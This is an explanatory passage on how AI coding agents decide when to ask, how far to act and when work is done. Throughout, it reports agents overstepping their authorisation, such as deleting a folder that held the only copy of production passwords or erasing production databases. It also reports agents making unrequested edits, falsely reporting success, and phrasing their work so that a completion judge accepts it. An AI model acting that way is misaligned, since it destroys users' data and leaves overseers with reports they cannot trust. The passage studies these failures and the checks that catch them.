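An agent with no work left loses nothing by spending the period on a search, and half the time the search spares the manager a question. An agent with one unit left has to postpone that work to search. If it asks instead and the manager is available, it can work while the manager answers and finish by the end of the period. Asking is the better choice in this case, though it raises from 0.5 to 0.75 the chance that the manager has to answer.

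The saving in this example is tiny, but the tendency extends beyond it. The researchers also solved cases in which the agent could search repeatedly. Adding one unit of work raised the expected number of answers from the human in at least 88% of them. The option to withdraw a question lowered the cost in all of those cases, and in 19% to 40% it also led to more answers, because the agent could ask early without giving up on the search. A developer who judges agents by how rarely they ask could therefore prefer the worse one.

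All this depends on the harness letting the agent continue after it asks a question. In Codex, an ordinary question ends the turn, so the agent can't work or search while it waits. It therefore has more reason to finish any work that doesn't depend on the answer before asking.

### Several agents and one person

Wang and colleagues give the example of two Codex agents that pause at the same moment to ask the same person a question. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, and the other whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The researchers prove that no priority score calculated from each task alone always puts the right question first, even if it accounts for the task's urgency and the chance that the agent can find the answer itself.

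The proof uses three purchases, A, B and C, each missing only one fact. The manager can answer one question per period, and one search settles whether the fact is in the records. Delaying A costs 4 per period, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the fact. Delaying B costs 1 per period, and its agent has a 10% chance. If A and B are the only purchases, the manager should answer A first, for a total cost of 6.10, compared with 6.135 for answering B first.

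Adding C, which has a delay cost of 0.5 and no chance of a successful search, reverses the order in which the manager should answer A and B, although nothing about either has changed. If the manager answers A first, B and C will probably both still need an answer. If the manager answers B first, A's agent will probably find the answer itself in the meantime, leaving the manager free for C. Answering B first now has a cost of 7.36, compared with 7.65 for answering A first.

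Such reversals are rare. Among 3,942 random sets of three tasks, adding the third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0% of sets and changed which question the manager should answer first in 0.8%. A simple priority score will therefore usually pick the right question, though no such score can be right every time.

### The pairwise policy

Finding the best plan for many tasks exactly soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible states multiplies with every task. Wang and colleagues therefore propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which estimates the future cost from smaller problems that a computer can solve exactly. It first calculates the cost Vᵢ of each task as if that task had a manager of its own, and then the cost Vᵢⱼ of each pair that shares one manager. The difference is the price that the two tasks pay for sharing:

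Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

If the manager is available half the time and two tasks with delay costs of 4 and 1 both need an answer before anything else can happen, the less urgent one waits two extra periods on average, which adds an extra cost of 2. The policy estimates the cost of the whole set by adding each task's individual cost and the extra cost for each pair. In every period, it chooses the combination of questions, searches and work with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future costs.

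The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still need their missing fact. When searches can no longer succeed and every answer has to come from the human, it is within a factor of two of optimal. There is no such general guarantee while searches may still succeed.

Comparing agents only in pairs can also miss a bottleneck. Suppose the manager is always available, and twelve agents each have nine periods of work left and one question. The manager can't answer all twelve questions in nine periods but can answer any two in time, so every pairwise price starts at zero, and asking now looks as good as asking later. If the policy breaks these ties by waiting, the total cost is 163 instead of the optimal 114. The researchers therefore break ties by answering a question immediately, which gives the optimum in this case.

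They compared the policy with the exact optimum in 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks. Its cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% at worst. On average, its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, and 29% lower than that of letting each agent finish its work, search once and then ask. But a policy in which each agent weighs searching against asking as if it had the manager to itself was only 1.24% above the optimum. With few tasks, then, nearly all the benefit comes from weighing searching against asking, even without coordination between agents. Coordination matters more in larger groups. In simulations, it reduced cost by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. The cases follow the researchers' own assumptions, so they show that the policy solves the stated problem well, but not whether real work resembles that problem.

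The researchers also had language models carry out the purchases. GPT-6.1 Sol extracted quotes, calculated costs, searched packets of six documents for the binding lead time and chose a supplier. The packets contained decoys such as drafts and outdated requirements, and a script played the manager. They ran ten sets of four tasks under each policy in each of four settings, with these average costs.

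| Manager available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Each agent for itself | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| One period in four | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| One period in four | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

Coordination made a clear difference only when the manager was rarely available and searching was expensive. In that case, a first search had a 0.24 probability of success and saved its own agent about 4.6 if it succeeded. Its expected benefit to that agent was therefore about 1.1, less than its cost of 1.5, so agents that considered only their own task never searched. Under the pairwise policy, they searched 3.6 times per set on average, because a success also freed the manager for the other three agents. The saving averaged 11% over only ten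 sets and varied widely, depending mostly on when the manager happened to be available. In a simulation of 5,000 sets, it averaged about 9%.

The model made no mistakes in its 640 choices of supplier, and it correctly judged every packet it searched. But a conventional program decided when to ask, using the true probabilities and costs. The study therefore shows that agents can carry out such a policy, but not whether a language model could work one out for itself.

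### When the agent's estimates are wrong

Real agents don't know these probabilities. Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving the pairwise policy wrong inputs, such as half the true chance that the fact was in the records. Its average cost rose from 0.10% above the optimum to at most 0.74% above. The worst single case was 10.3% above, when the inputs understated how often the human was available. Errors of this size are therefore tolerable on average, but Ding and colleagues compared language models' stated confidence with their accuracy and found that the models can be much further off.

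Overconfidence is particularly harmful because the agent uses the same estimate to decide whether to ask. Suppose the agent that moves the customer accounts puts the chance that new numbers are acceptable at 0.999, when it is really 0.9. It then values the answer at less than 0.05, so it issues the new numbers without asking. The result is worth 5 on average, while asking would have brought 9.8, before subtracting anything for the interruption. An agent that considers only one reading of the request effectively uses a probability of 1, so it values asking at zero. The agents in Wang and colleagues' work don't have this problem, because they know from the start which fact is missing.

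Liu and Gottron report in *Optimal Termination in LLM-Based Decision Support* that models without special training typically gather too much or too little information before they commit to a decision.

Users can also answer incorrectly, although Wang and colleagues assume they never do. If the user misreads the question about account numbers one time in twenty and gives the wrong answer, the question's value drops from 1.8 to about 1.5, which would rarely change the decision to ask. A wrong search result can do more damage. If the agent mistakes an outdated lead time in an old order for the current one, it withdraws the question that would have exposed the error. The case for asking is therefore stronger when the records are less reliable.

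The calculation also leaves out making a guess and correcting it later, the option that matters most to those who want agents to keep working. Once Wang and colleagues' agents have finished their independent work, they can only search or wait, even if a wrong guess would take only half an hour to undo and the manager won't be back until morning. The results therefore can't settle whether an agent should ask or guess, and the researchers suggest adding guesses and rework to the calculation.

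Someone also has to decide how heavily to penalize each question. In the example with repeated searches, raising the penalty from 1.5 to 8 changes the best plan from asking at once to asking after three failed searches. An agent has no obvious way to tell which figure fits its user. Dong and colleagues chose the penalties themselves and applied the same one to every question, though they warn that an agent that asks too often can lose the user's trust. Horvitz let users set LookOut's two thresholds directly, which is easier than assigning a number to an interruption but still requires users to know what they want.

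Finally, people's availability follows patterns. A manager may look in at noon, answer everything that is waiting within ten minutes and not return until evening. An agent that spends those ten minutes on one more search and sends its question at 12:15 must wait until evening for an answer. It would have done better to ask before noon and withdraw the question if the search succeeded.

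## The case for stopping at the limits of the request

An agent often sees more that it could do than the user asked for. While fixing three failing tests, it may notice a slow database query, a badly named function and an outdated page of documentation. People who want agents to stop at the limits of the request think the request sets both what the agent has to do and where it has to stop. On this view, speeding up the query is a mistake even if the new query works, because the user now has to check a change they never asked for.

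A request includes whatever it plainly implies. An agent that renames a function also has to update the code that calls it, or the program will break. Supporters of this view can therefore accept most instructions to finish everything, but they disagree about what "everything" covers.

### The developers' rules

According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes goes beyond an open-ended feature request by fixing nearby code, extending behaviour that the task didn't mention, or adding more test files than the change needs. Anthropic suggests adding a paragraph to the system prompt to prevent this. Under its instructions, an agent that finds an existing bug or slow code should leave it alone and report it in its summary, unless the requested behaviour can't work without a fix. If the request is ambiguous, the agent should implement only the interpretation that the wording and the surrounding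 code best support. It can test its work in any way, but it should leave new tests in the project only if the user asked for them or the project already keeps tests for that kind of change.

Anthropic reports that this paragraph substantially reduces unrequested additions and test code, with no measurable change in task success. The company gives no figures, and a success score doesn't measure whether users would have liked the extras.

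At high effort settings, the earlier Claude Fable 5 tended to tidy up without being asked. Anthropic suggests telling it that a bug fix doesn't require cleaning up the surrounding code, and that it shouldn't design for needs the user may never have. The model also occasionally took actions nobody had requested, such as drafting an email or making backup copies of a project's code.

Another of Anthropic's rules covers messages that contain no request. If the user is describing a problem, asking a question or thinking aloud, the agent should report what it finds and stop. For example, if a user writes that the checkout page has been slow since Tuesday, an agent that restarts the server may make the page fast again but erase the evidence that would have explained the slowdown. Anthropic includes this exception even in the text that tells Claude Fable 5.1 to work autonomously and not to ask permission,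 so an agent told to persist may still need to stop after giving a diagnosis.

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. They should avoid irreversible actions where possible, keep their actions in proportion to the objective and spare the user bad surprises. But they should balance this against finishing the task quickly and well, which leaves more to the model's judgement than Anthropic's paragraph does. The October 2025 version of the Spec presents controlling side effects and staying within bounds as ways to limit the damage from the assistant's own errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI updated the Spec in August 2026, but none of the changes named in its *Model Release Notes* concerns scope.

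OpenAI describes the Spec as a target that its models don't yet fully meet. Its published compliance tests cover text conversations but not agents, so they don't show how well its agents follow these rules.

### What an extra change costs the user

Every extra change gives the reviewer more to read. If an agent is asked to fix a fault and also tidies the file, the reviewer has to work out which lines fix the fault and which only tidy. If the tidying is unwelcome, they have to separate the two before they can keep the fix. Extra changes can also break things, and they make later faults harder to trace, because developers have to suspect those changes as well as the fix.

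An agent often has access to more than it has permission to change. A user who wants three tests fixed usually gives the agent access to the whole project, because the fault could be anywhere. But a slow query the agent finds there may belong to another team, in which case the user couldn't have authorised changing it even if they had liked the idea.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the faster query saves 30 minutes for a user who wants it. Reviewing the change takes 10 minutes and dealing with any new fault takes another 6 on average, so the user gains 14 minutes. A user who doesn't want the change loses 16 minutes, 10 to review it and 6 to remove it. If p is the probability that the user wants the change, making it unasked saves 30p − 16 minutes on average.

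The agent could instead mention the query in its closing message. Reading the message takes one minute, and a user who wants the change can then ask for it, so the suggestion is worth 14p − 1 minutes, where p is the probability that the user wants the change. Suggesting the change is better than silence if p is above about 0.07, and better than making the change unasked if p is below about 0.94.

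This wide range depends on the user being able to accept the suggestion easily. If ordering the change later takes another 10 minutes, because the user has to start a new session and explain the project again, the suggestion is worth only 4p − 1. The agent should then make the change itself once p exceeds about 0.58.

### What a good colleague would do

Critics of strict limits reply that a good colleague fixes what is plainly broken. A programmer who is repairing tests and sees a line that writes customers' passwords to a log file will remove it without being asked. An agent is even better placed to do this, because it has just read the relevant files and can make the fix in seconds.

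A colleague usually knows things that the agent doesn't, which may include who owns the file, whether someone is already working on the problem, and whether the strange behaviour is deliberate. Without this knowledge, the agent sometimes mistakes something unfamiliar for something broken. For example, a check that looks redundant may be there to handle a customer whose data arrives in an odd format.

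Anthropic's compromise is for the agent to suggest extra work at the end, such as clean-up, documentation or a file change that the task didn't require. The user can accept or ignore these suggestions. If the agent sees a real problem with the task itself, it should say so in a sentence or two, state its assumptions and carry on. If the user still wants the original version after hearing the concern, the agent should deliver it in full.

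The compromise works well for the slow query but less well for the passwords. If the user is away until morning, the program keeps logging passwords all night despite the agent's note. Even a user who is there may overlook the note among ten other suggestions.

### Finding overrun in a log

To measure how often agents go on too long, Bi and colleagues define a test that a program can apply to an agent's log. The log shows overrun if it contains a final output followed by at least one more step by the agent, and a language model classifies the later steps as continuing the activity.

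This test depends on the agent having announced an answer, so it would miss the agent in the simulated house that kept wandering after switching on the lamp. It would also miss most overrun in the basic loop, where a closing message ends the run and any surplus work comes before it. Bi and colleagues separately check for loops by testing whether a group of steps repeats the previous group without progress, but this wouldn't catch an agent that keeps finding new things to polish, because its steps don't repeat.

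Automatic diagnosis is also unreliable. Bi and colleagues planted ten kinds of failure, including overrun, in 303 logs. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, their method included the right kind among its diagnoses in 45.9% of logs, compared with 18.2% for a model that read the whole log. The planted failures all prevented the agent from completing its task, so these results don't cover an agent that completes its task and then keeps working.

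Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, replayed successful runs by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified to find when the work first seemed complete, meaning that all of the agent's own tests passed. They graded 3,031 patches (sets of changes to a program) that the agent kept editing after that point. In 97.3% of cases, the earlier version would already have passed the benchmark's tests. The later edits were therefore rarely needed for success, though an agent that always stopped at the first pass would have lost the other 2.7%. The study included only successful runs, so it doesn't measure how often agents spoil a working patch.

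### Whether another revision helps

Written answers have no tests that turn green, so developers often have one model write a draft, a second criticise it and the first revise it, for a fixed number of rounds. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tried to stop this process when the drafts no longer change in meaning. A small program converts each draft into a list of 384 numbers, e, that represents its meaning. The distance between draft t and the one before it is

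dₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁)

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. The loop stops after two distances in a row below 0.06, or after six rounds at the latest.

One question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, and the reference answer is no. The first draft had 16 words, and the next three had 82, 110 and 162. The distances between successive drafts were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped at the fourth draft. A language model rated the drafts' quality at 0.54, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The final draft was about ten times as long as the first and scored the same as the second.

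Shrivastava compared several stopping rules on the same draft answers to 60 questions that require combining facts from several texts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote, criticised and scored the drafts.

| When the loop stops | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | 0.700 |
| After the third draft | 3.0 | −53% | 0.671 |
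| When the meaning stops changing | 3.9 | −38% | 0.666 |
| When the meaning stops changing or the score stops rising | 2.4 | +129% | 0.666 |
| When the critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.670 |
| After the sixth draft | 6.0 | 0% | 0.670 |
| At the best-scoring draft, picked in hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | 0.785 |

Ending a run once revisions no longer changed the draft's meaning saved more than a third of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. But keeping the first draft used far fewer tokens and scored higher, although the difference in score could be due to chance. Scoring every draft to decide when to stop used more tokens than it saved. The critic's approval never ended a run before the sixth round, which suggests that a model asked to find faults will keep finding them.

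The last row shows that some revisions did help, but none of the practical rules reliably identified them. Part of this gap is probably noise, since the highest of several unreliable scores tends to be high even when the drafts are equally good. The questions also have short answers, which a single draft can often get right. A long report might gain much more from revision, and Shrivastava names long-form writing as the natural next test. The result is therefore only weak evidence against revising in general, though it is better evidence that an agent shouldn't assume its latest version is its best.

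Extra review can also lead an agent to do more than the user requested. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), one model criticises another's plans and code. For one task, the user wanted a new option in a tool that writes tables. Without the review, the agent made a 24-line change that passed the hidden tests. When the review was included, the reviewer asked what would happen if someone called a related function separately. Nobody rejected the question as outside the task, so the agent added that function and removed an existing setting. The resulting 32-line patch failed the tests. This is a single case, and the same kind of review sometimes led the agent to the real bug.

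### Edits nobody asked for

*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) measures unnecessary changes against a known smallest fix. It uses 400 short Python functions, each with one or two tiny planted bugs, so the smallest fix is to reverse the bugs. In one example, a one-line correction passed all five tests, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly input checks and conversions that no test required.

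Their measure counts the units of code (names, operators, brackets and so on) that separate the model's version from the faulty one, as a share of the longer version. It then subtracts the same figure for the smallest fix. For example, if the smallest fix to a 100-unit function replaces one unit and the model replaces 20, the excess is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. The average across current models from several companies was 0.195.

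When the researchers added a request to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell to 0.131 and the share of correct repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 at high effort, the excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159. Experienced developers also compared 100 pairs of working repairs. In 94.8% of the pairs where a majority had a preference, the majority found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review. In a separate sample of 100 large repairs, about 82% of those that reviewers could classify contained unnecessary changes, and the rest were legitimate alternative fixes.

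The smallest fix is less obvious in a whole project with a real bug, so Goel and colleagues undid each block of an agent's changes, one at a time, and reran the benchmark's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. They graded the developers' own patches the same way.

The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. But most of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified were tests (61%) or documentation (13%), and 21% were code. On average, 11% of the blocks of code in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in a developer's. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers, and three versions of Gemini Flash left more. However, when the researchers also used the developers' patches to help decide what was needed, the agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers. That standard favours the developers,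 because their own work is the reference.

So agents don't clearly write more superfluous code than people do, at least when they succeed. This is compatible with the findings of Zhu and colleagues, because they compared models with the smallest possible fix, which human programmers often exceed too. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks that mostly involve building new features, code made up 58% of the extra edits. Models that solved more of its tasks also left more unneeded code. The correlation suggests that the problem won't disappear as models become more capable, though it doesn't show that the extra code helped them.

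The unneeded code changed what the program did in 89% of the blocks that Goel and colleagues examined, for instance by raising or hiding an error on certain inputs. A reviewer therefore can't skip it. Some of it may be useful, because a benchmark's tests don't cover everything a user wants.

The case for the extra tests is stronger. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, and the tests that agents had added caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the projects' existing tests in the same files. The tests that agents had added or strengthened also caught 22.7% of the bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed. Following Anthropic's advice to leave few new tests in a project may therefore reduce protection against bugs, and a score based on the benchmark's tests would hardly show the loss.

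Stopping sooner would do little about unneeded code. The agents wrote the surplus into the fix itself, so the 3,031 patches already contained nearly all of their final code when the agents' own tests first passed. Removing the surplus afterwards is risky. When Goel and colleagues asked models to justify every change and drop what they couldn't defend, the models found only 35.5% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they dropped was needed. Automatic pruning with the tests available to the agent found 67.3% but broke about one patch in nine. The instruction that Zhu and colleagues tested takes effect before the model has written anything.

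### Actions nobody authorised

An agent with access to files and commands can also exceed its permission outside the code. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, call an action overeager if the request doesn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads sensitive data. In their main example, the user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of some production passwords. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. A benchmark that checked only whether the junk files were gone would have counted this as a success.

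The researchers ran four coding agents with several models through 500 such scenarios, none of which contained a malicious instruction. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. The harness thus mattered more than the choice of model. OpenHands also completed 74.8% of the tasks, compared with 69.9% for Claude Code, so asking first did not appear to reduce how much work it finished. However, the researchers excluded OpenHands runs that timed out, which may make it look better than it is.

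Agents overstepped less often when the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised, but the size of the effect varied between sets of scenarios. In a smaller set of 76 scenarios in Claude Code, agents overstepped in 0% to 3.9% of runs with that passage and 15.8% to 21.1% without it, depending on the model. For GLM-4.6, the difference was 17.1 percentage points in this set but 2.6 in the larger one, where the researchers varied the wording, files and other features at the same time.

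These rates come from models available in May 2026, with the agents' permission prompts switched off. In a sample of 50 runs, a human reviewer considered about a quarter of the automatic judge's flags false alarms, all in one type of scenario. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.5% of 10,000 runs, but it concentrated on the scenarios that most often provoked such behaviour in each agent, so the figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

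Even rare cases of an agent exceeding its request can be serious. Qu and colleagues cite an agent from the software company Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and a Cursor agent that erased a company's production database and its backup in 2026. Persistence adds to the risk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model often kept trying where earlier ones had stopped and returned to the user, and that the company paused access to the model.

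### What would count against restraint

The experiments with restraint so far found no loss in task success, but they measured only whether the agent did the requested work, not what users missed by not getting extra work. A fairer trial would give people the same agents for several weeks, with and without an instruction to stay within the request, and compare the total time users spend in each group. That total should include reviewing and undoing extras in one group, and asking for the same work later in the other. Restraint would take more time than it saves if the restrained agents' users had the higher total.

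Developers could also count how often users accept the suggestions an agent makes at the end of a job. If users approve nearly every suggestion of a certain kind, such as correcting a misspelt comment, the agent could treat those changes as part of the request instead of asking for confirmation.

Neither measure would capture suggestions that nobody follows up. Finding those would require reviewing the faults agents reported but left alone, and counting how many later did damage that an immediate fix would have prevented. Someone could also keep discarded tests outside the project and count the later bugs they would have caught.

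## The case for letting a separate check decide that work is done

An agent usually decides for itself when the work is finished, whether it persists, asks questions or keeps to the request. Supporters of a separate completion check think the agent is a poor judge of this. An agent that misread the request at the start will probably misread it again when it checks the result against it, and one that forgot a file has no reason to remember it at the end.

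On this view, the agent may propose that the work is done, but a separate check must confirm it. Designs differ in how much they rely on the agent's own account of its work. They range from a harness that only prompts the same model to look again, the weakest design, to a program that checks the evidence for every claim in the agent's answer, the strongest.

### An agent that reviews its own work

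In Codex, a user can type /goal followed by an objective, and the agent then keeps working when it would otherwise stop and wait. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the goal text is both the starting prompt and the standard Codex uses to judge whether the task is complete. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, notes that the feature seems to work mainly through prompts the harness inserts whenever the agent stops. The loop ends when the model judges the goal complete or the token budget runs out.

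Such a prompt can tell the model to list every requirement, find current evidence for each one and treat any doubt as a sign that work remains. This helps against carelessness, because a model that stopped after announcing "I'll now run the tests" has to go back and run them. But the reviewer is the same model, working from the same conversation. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* says that Codex stops once it is "confident" that it has reached the stopping condition, so an overconfident agent still stops too soon.

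OpenAI instead relies on defining "done" clearly before the work starts. It suggests that a move to a new system might count as done when the new version passes its tests and it is still possible to go back to the old one.

### Claude Code's goal command

Claude Code has a command with the same name, but a different model makes the decision. Anthropic describes how it works in the product's documentation. The user types a condition, for example that all tests in a certain folder pass, and the agent starts work with that condition as its instruction. Each time the agent would normally return control, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a smaller, faster model. That model gives one of three verdicts, with a short reason:

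- "Not yet met": the agent continues and takes the reason as guidance.
- "Met": the harness clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- "Impossible": the harness clears the goal and records a failure.

Without the last verdict, an agent allowed to stop only on success could not honestly end an impossible task. The harness also returns control if the agent answers the judge several times in a row without using a tool. If a command is still running in the background when the agent stops, the harness postpones the verdict because there is no result to judge yet.

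The judging model reads only the conversation. It can't open files or run commands, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that the agent's output can show have been met. A good condition includes a measurable end state, the command that proves it, and anything that must not change. "All tests in test/auth pass" works because the agent runs the tests and the result appears in the conversation.

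Even then, the conversation can mislead the judge. Suppose the agent runs the tests, sees them pass, tidies one more function and stops. The conversation shows a real pass, but for the code as it was before the last edit. The judge has to detect that edit and require another test run.

Model judges are far from reliable at spotting false success, and consulting one repeatedly raises the chance of a wrong acceptance. Suppose an agent can't finish a job, and the judge wrongly accepts unfinished work one time in ten. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts the work by the tenth attempt is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real errors are not independent, because the judge sees much the same conversation each time, but every attempt gives the agent another chance to describe the work in a way that satisfies the judge. An ordinary test, by contrast, returns the same result for the same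 code, however often the agent tries to stop.

### A second model that inspects the result

A judge is harder to mislead if it can look at the work itself. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides a job among three roles. A manager keeps a list of the requirements and their status but has no access to the computer. An executor carries out one piece of work at a time. An auditor then inspects the files, programs and screens with read-only tools. The auditor receives the executor's report, which helps it find the right files, but not the history of how the executor worked.

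The manager marks a requirement as completed only if a clean audit supports it. It can then order more work, declare the task done, report that it is blocked or ask the user for information or permission.

In one test, the agent had to use LibreOffice, an office program, to correct the heading styles in a document. Without the auditor and manager, it edited the file directly and stopped when the headings looked right. It scored 0 because the task required using LibreOffice. With the full system, the agent used the program as instructed, the auditor read the document's code to confirm the style of all 15 headings, and the score was 0.89.

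All three roles used the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus. On WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine graphical programs with the command line, the share of tasks fully completed rose from 51.8% to 80.7%, but the system used 2.3 times as many tokens. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the share rose from 69.7% to 77.2%, and the system used 24% fewer tokens. The auditor used 19% to 38% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark.

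These gains can't all be attributed to the check, because the system also splits the task into pieces and gives the executor a fresh context for each. Gains were smaller, and sometimes negative, on short analytical tasks. Ma and colleagues point out that an audit can reveal a wrong result but can't give the model an ability it lacks.

### Tests that must pass

When a program can test the result, no model needs to judge it. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code can install a "Stop hook", which can run a script whenever the agent tries to finish. If the script runs the project's tests and keeps the agent from stopping when one fails, an agent that has fixed only two of three failing tests can't stop there, whatever it writes in its closing message.

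*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) applies this to whole jobs. A model first turns the user's goal into a sequence of steps, each with a check that a computer can run. The harness then works through the steps, runs each check and records the result. It can mark the task as done only if every check has passed. Otherwise the run ends in a stall, which is an acknowledged failure.

Deng proves that no run can end in false success if three conditions hold:

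1. A passed check means that its step really is complete.
2. The agent can't reach "done" without passing the checks.
3. The checks together cover the whole goal.

A run that ends as done has met its goal if three conditions hold: the harness ends a run as done only when every check has passed, a check passes only when its step is complete, and completing every step achieves the goal. Developers can establish the first condition by inspecting the harness. The last is much harder to secure, because a language model writes the plan.

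Deng ran three systems with three models on 70 programming tasks, five times each. Twenty tasks were small exercises with traps, and 50 were real bugs from the SWE-bench Lite collection. Goal-Autopilot falsely reported success in 0.95% of runs. The rate was 8.10% for Reflexion, in which the model reflects on its mistakes and tries again, and 25.05% for StateFlow, which also works through defined steps but doesn't require the checks.

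However, Goal-Autopilot repaired none of the real bugs. Of 750 attempts, 745 stalled and 5 ended in false success. Across all the tasks, it finished about 8% of runs correctly, compared with 28% for StateFlow. In 93% of the stalls, a preliminary audit had rejected the plan before the agent started work. The rate of false success is therefore low mostly because so many runs stopped before any work began, and the experiment provides much less evidence about how well the checks work once an agent has something to hand over.

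For unattended work, Deng would rather have a job stall than produce a wrong repair. A stalled job leaves the bug unfixed, but someone can pick it up in the morning, whereas a wrong repair may already be in use by then. StateFlow produced 253 wrong repairs on the same bugs.

The method can also miss finished work. In a small pilot, the agent completed two of four tasks correctly but ran out of time before the last check had run, so the harness never marked them as done.

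### Evidence for every claim

Tests suit work that produces a program, but many agents gather facts and report an answer, such as last quarter's sales, for which no test suite exists. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Jason Liu of the University of California San Diego proposes a method for such tasks called Evidence-Carrying Termination, which uses three records.

The contract, which the agent doesn't write, lists every answer the task requires. For each answer, it specifies which calculations may produce it, which entity and period the evidence must be about, how many pieces of evidence it needs, and how much rounding error is acceptable.

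The ledger holds the results of the agent's tool calls. Each entry, or receipt, identifies the call and records whether it succeeded, whether the result was valid, and which entity and dates it covers. It also contains hashes, which are short codes that change if the data used to compute them change.

The certificate is the agent's proposal to finish. For each required answer, it gives the value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that derives the value from those receipts. It also includes hashes of the task description and the ledger, so the agent can't reuse a certificate from another task or from an earlier state of the evidence.

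A verifier, which is an ordinary program without a language model, then examines the certificate in a fixed order:

1. The hashes and the task's identity must match.
2. The ledger must contain no duplicate or conflicting receipts, and the certificate must contain every required answer and no forbidden extras.
3. Every receipt that the agent cites must exist and come from a successful call with a valid result.
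4. The number of receipts, the entity and the dates must fit the contract.
5. The contract must allow the calculation.
6. Repeating the calculation must give the stated value.

If everything passes, the verifier returns "complete". At the first failure it returns "continue" with reason codes that the agent can use to fix the problem. An error in the verifier itself also leads to "continue".

Suppose a user asks for a shop's total sales from January to March. The contract requires one answer that is the sum of exactly three monthly records for that shop and year. The agent retrieves 120 for January and 150 for February. The reply to its March request looks normal but contains an error, which the agent overlooks. It proposes a total of 270 and cites the two receipts it has.

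The hashes match, the total is present and both receipts are valid. But the contract requires three records and the certificate cites two, so the verifier returns "continue" without checking the arithmetic. The arithmetic is correct (120 + 150 = 270), so a judge that checked only the sum would have let the agent finish.

Citing the failed March call wouldn't help, because the verifier rejects receipts from unsuccessful calls. Last year's March figure wouldn't work either, because the dates would be wrong. When the agent repeats the request and receives 130, the ledger changes and so does its hash. The agent then has to submit a new certificate with three receipts and a total of 400. If it wrote 390, the verifier would find the mistake when it repeated the calculation.

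If the March record doesn't exist, no certificate can pass unless the contract allows for missing data. The verifier has no verdict for this situation. Liu has a separate controller decide that the agent is stuck, because a failed check doesn't prove that nothing more can be done.

### Two experiments with planted faults

To test the verifier, Liu generated small artificial data sets with six kinds of task: looking up a value, adding values, ranking, comparing periods, combining levels of a hierarchy and recognising missing data. The main test used 36 tasks, each with one state in which the agent was entitled to finish and eight states (288 in total) with a planted fault, such as evidence about the wrong entity, a missing answer or an altered total.

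The verifier accepted none of the 288 faulty states. The main alternative, a completion critic taken from existing agent software, accepted 252 of them. It rejected only the 36 in which the agent was repeating a call although it had another way forward. Neither rejected any of the 36 sound states.

That gap reveals little about model judges, because the critic produced all of these verdicts using fixed shortcuts, without calling a model. A fairer comparison is with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the full record of the run. It accepted 56 of the faulty states, about 19%, and rejected half of the sound ones.

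Another comparison rule checked only the outcome, against the correct answers. It accepted 144 of the 288 faulty states, probably because half of the faults damaged the evidence but left the answer correct. Liu's term "unsafe" therefore means that a completion was unsupported, and the user may still have received the correct figure.

Liu also removed the verifier's checks one at a time. The verifier accepted all 36 states with missing answers when it no longer searched for them, and every state with altered values when it no longer repeated the calculation. Removing the check on failed calls changed nothing in this test, because other checks caught the same faults.

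In the second experiment, agents could respond to the verdict and continue. Each of 24 new tasks had two starting states, one finished and one incomplete that the agent could repair. The agent could make up to four decisions and three further tool calls. Liu ran each task three times from each starting state under each of four ways of deciding, for 576 runs in all, and set aside two tasks that tested a problem outside the verifier's scope. The table shows the results for the other 22.

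| What decides | Unsupported endings, of 66 incomplete starts | Supported completions, of all 132 runs | Finished work refused, of 66 finished starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic | 47 | 84 | 0 |
| The critic, with one attempt to recover when stuck | 40 | 92 | 0 |
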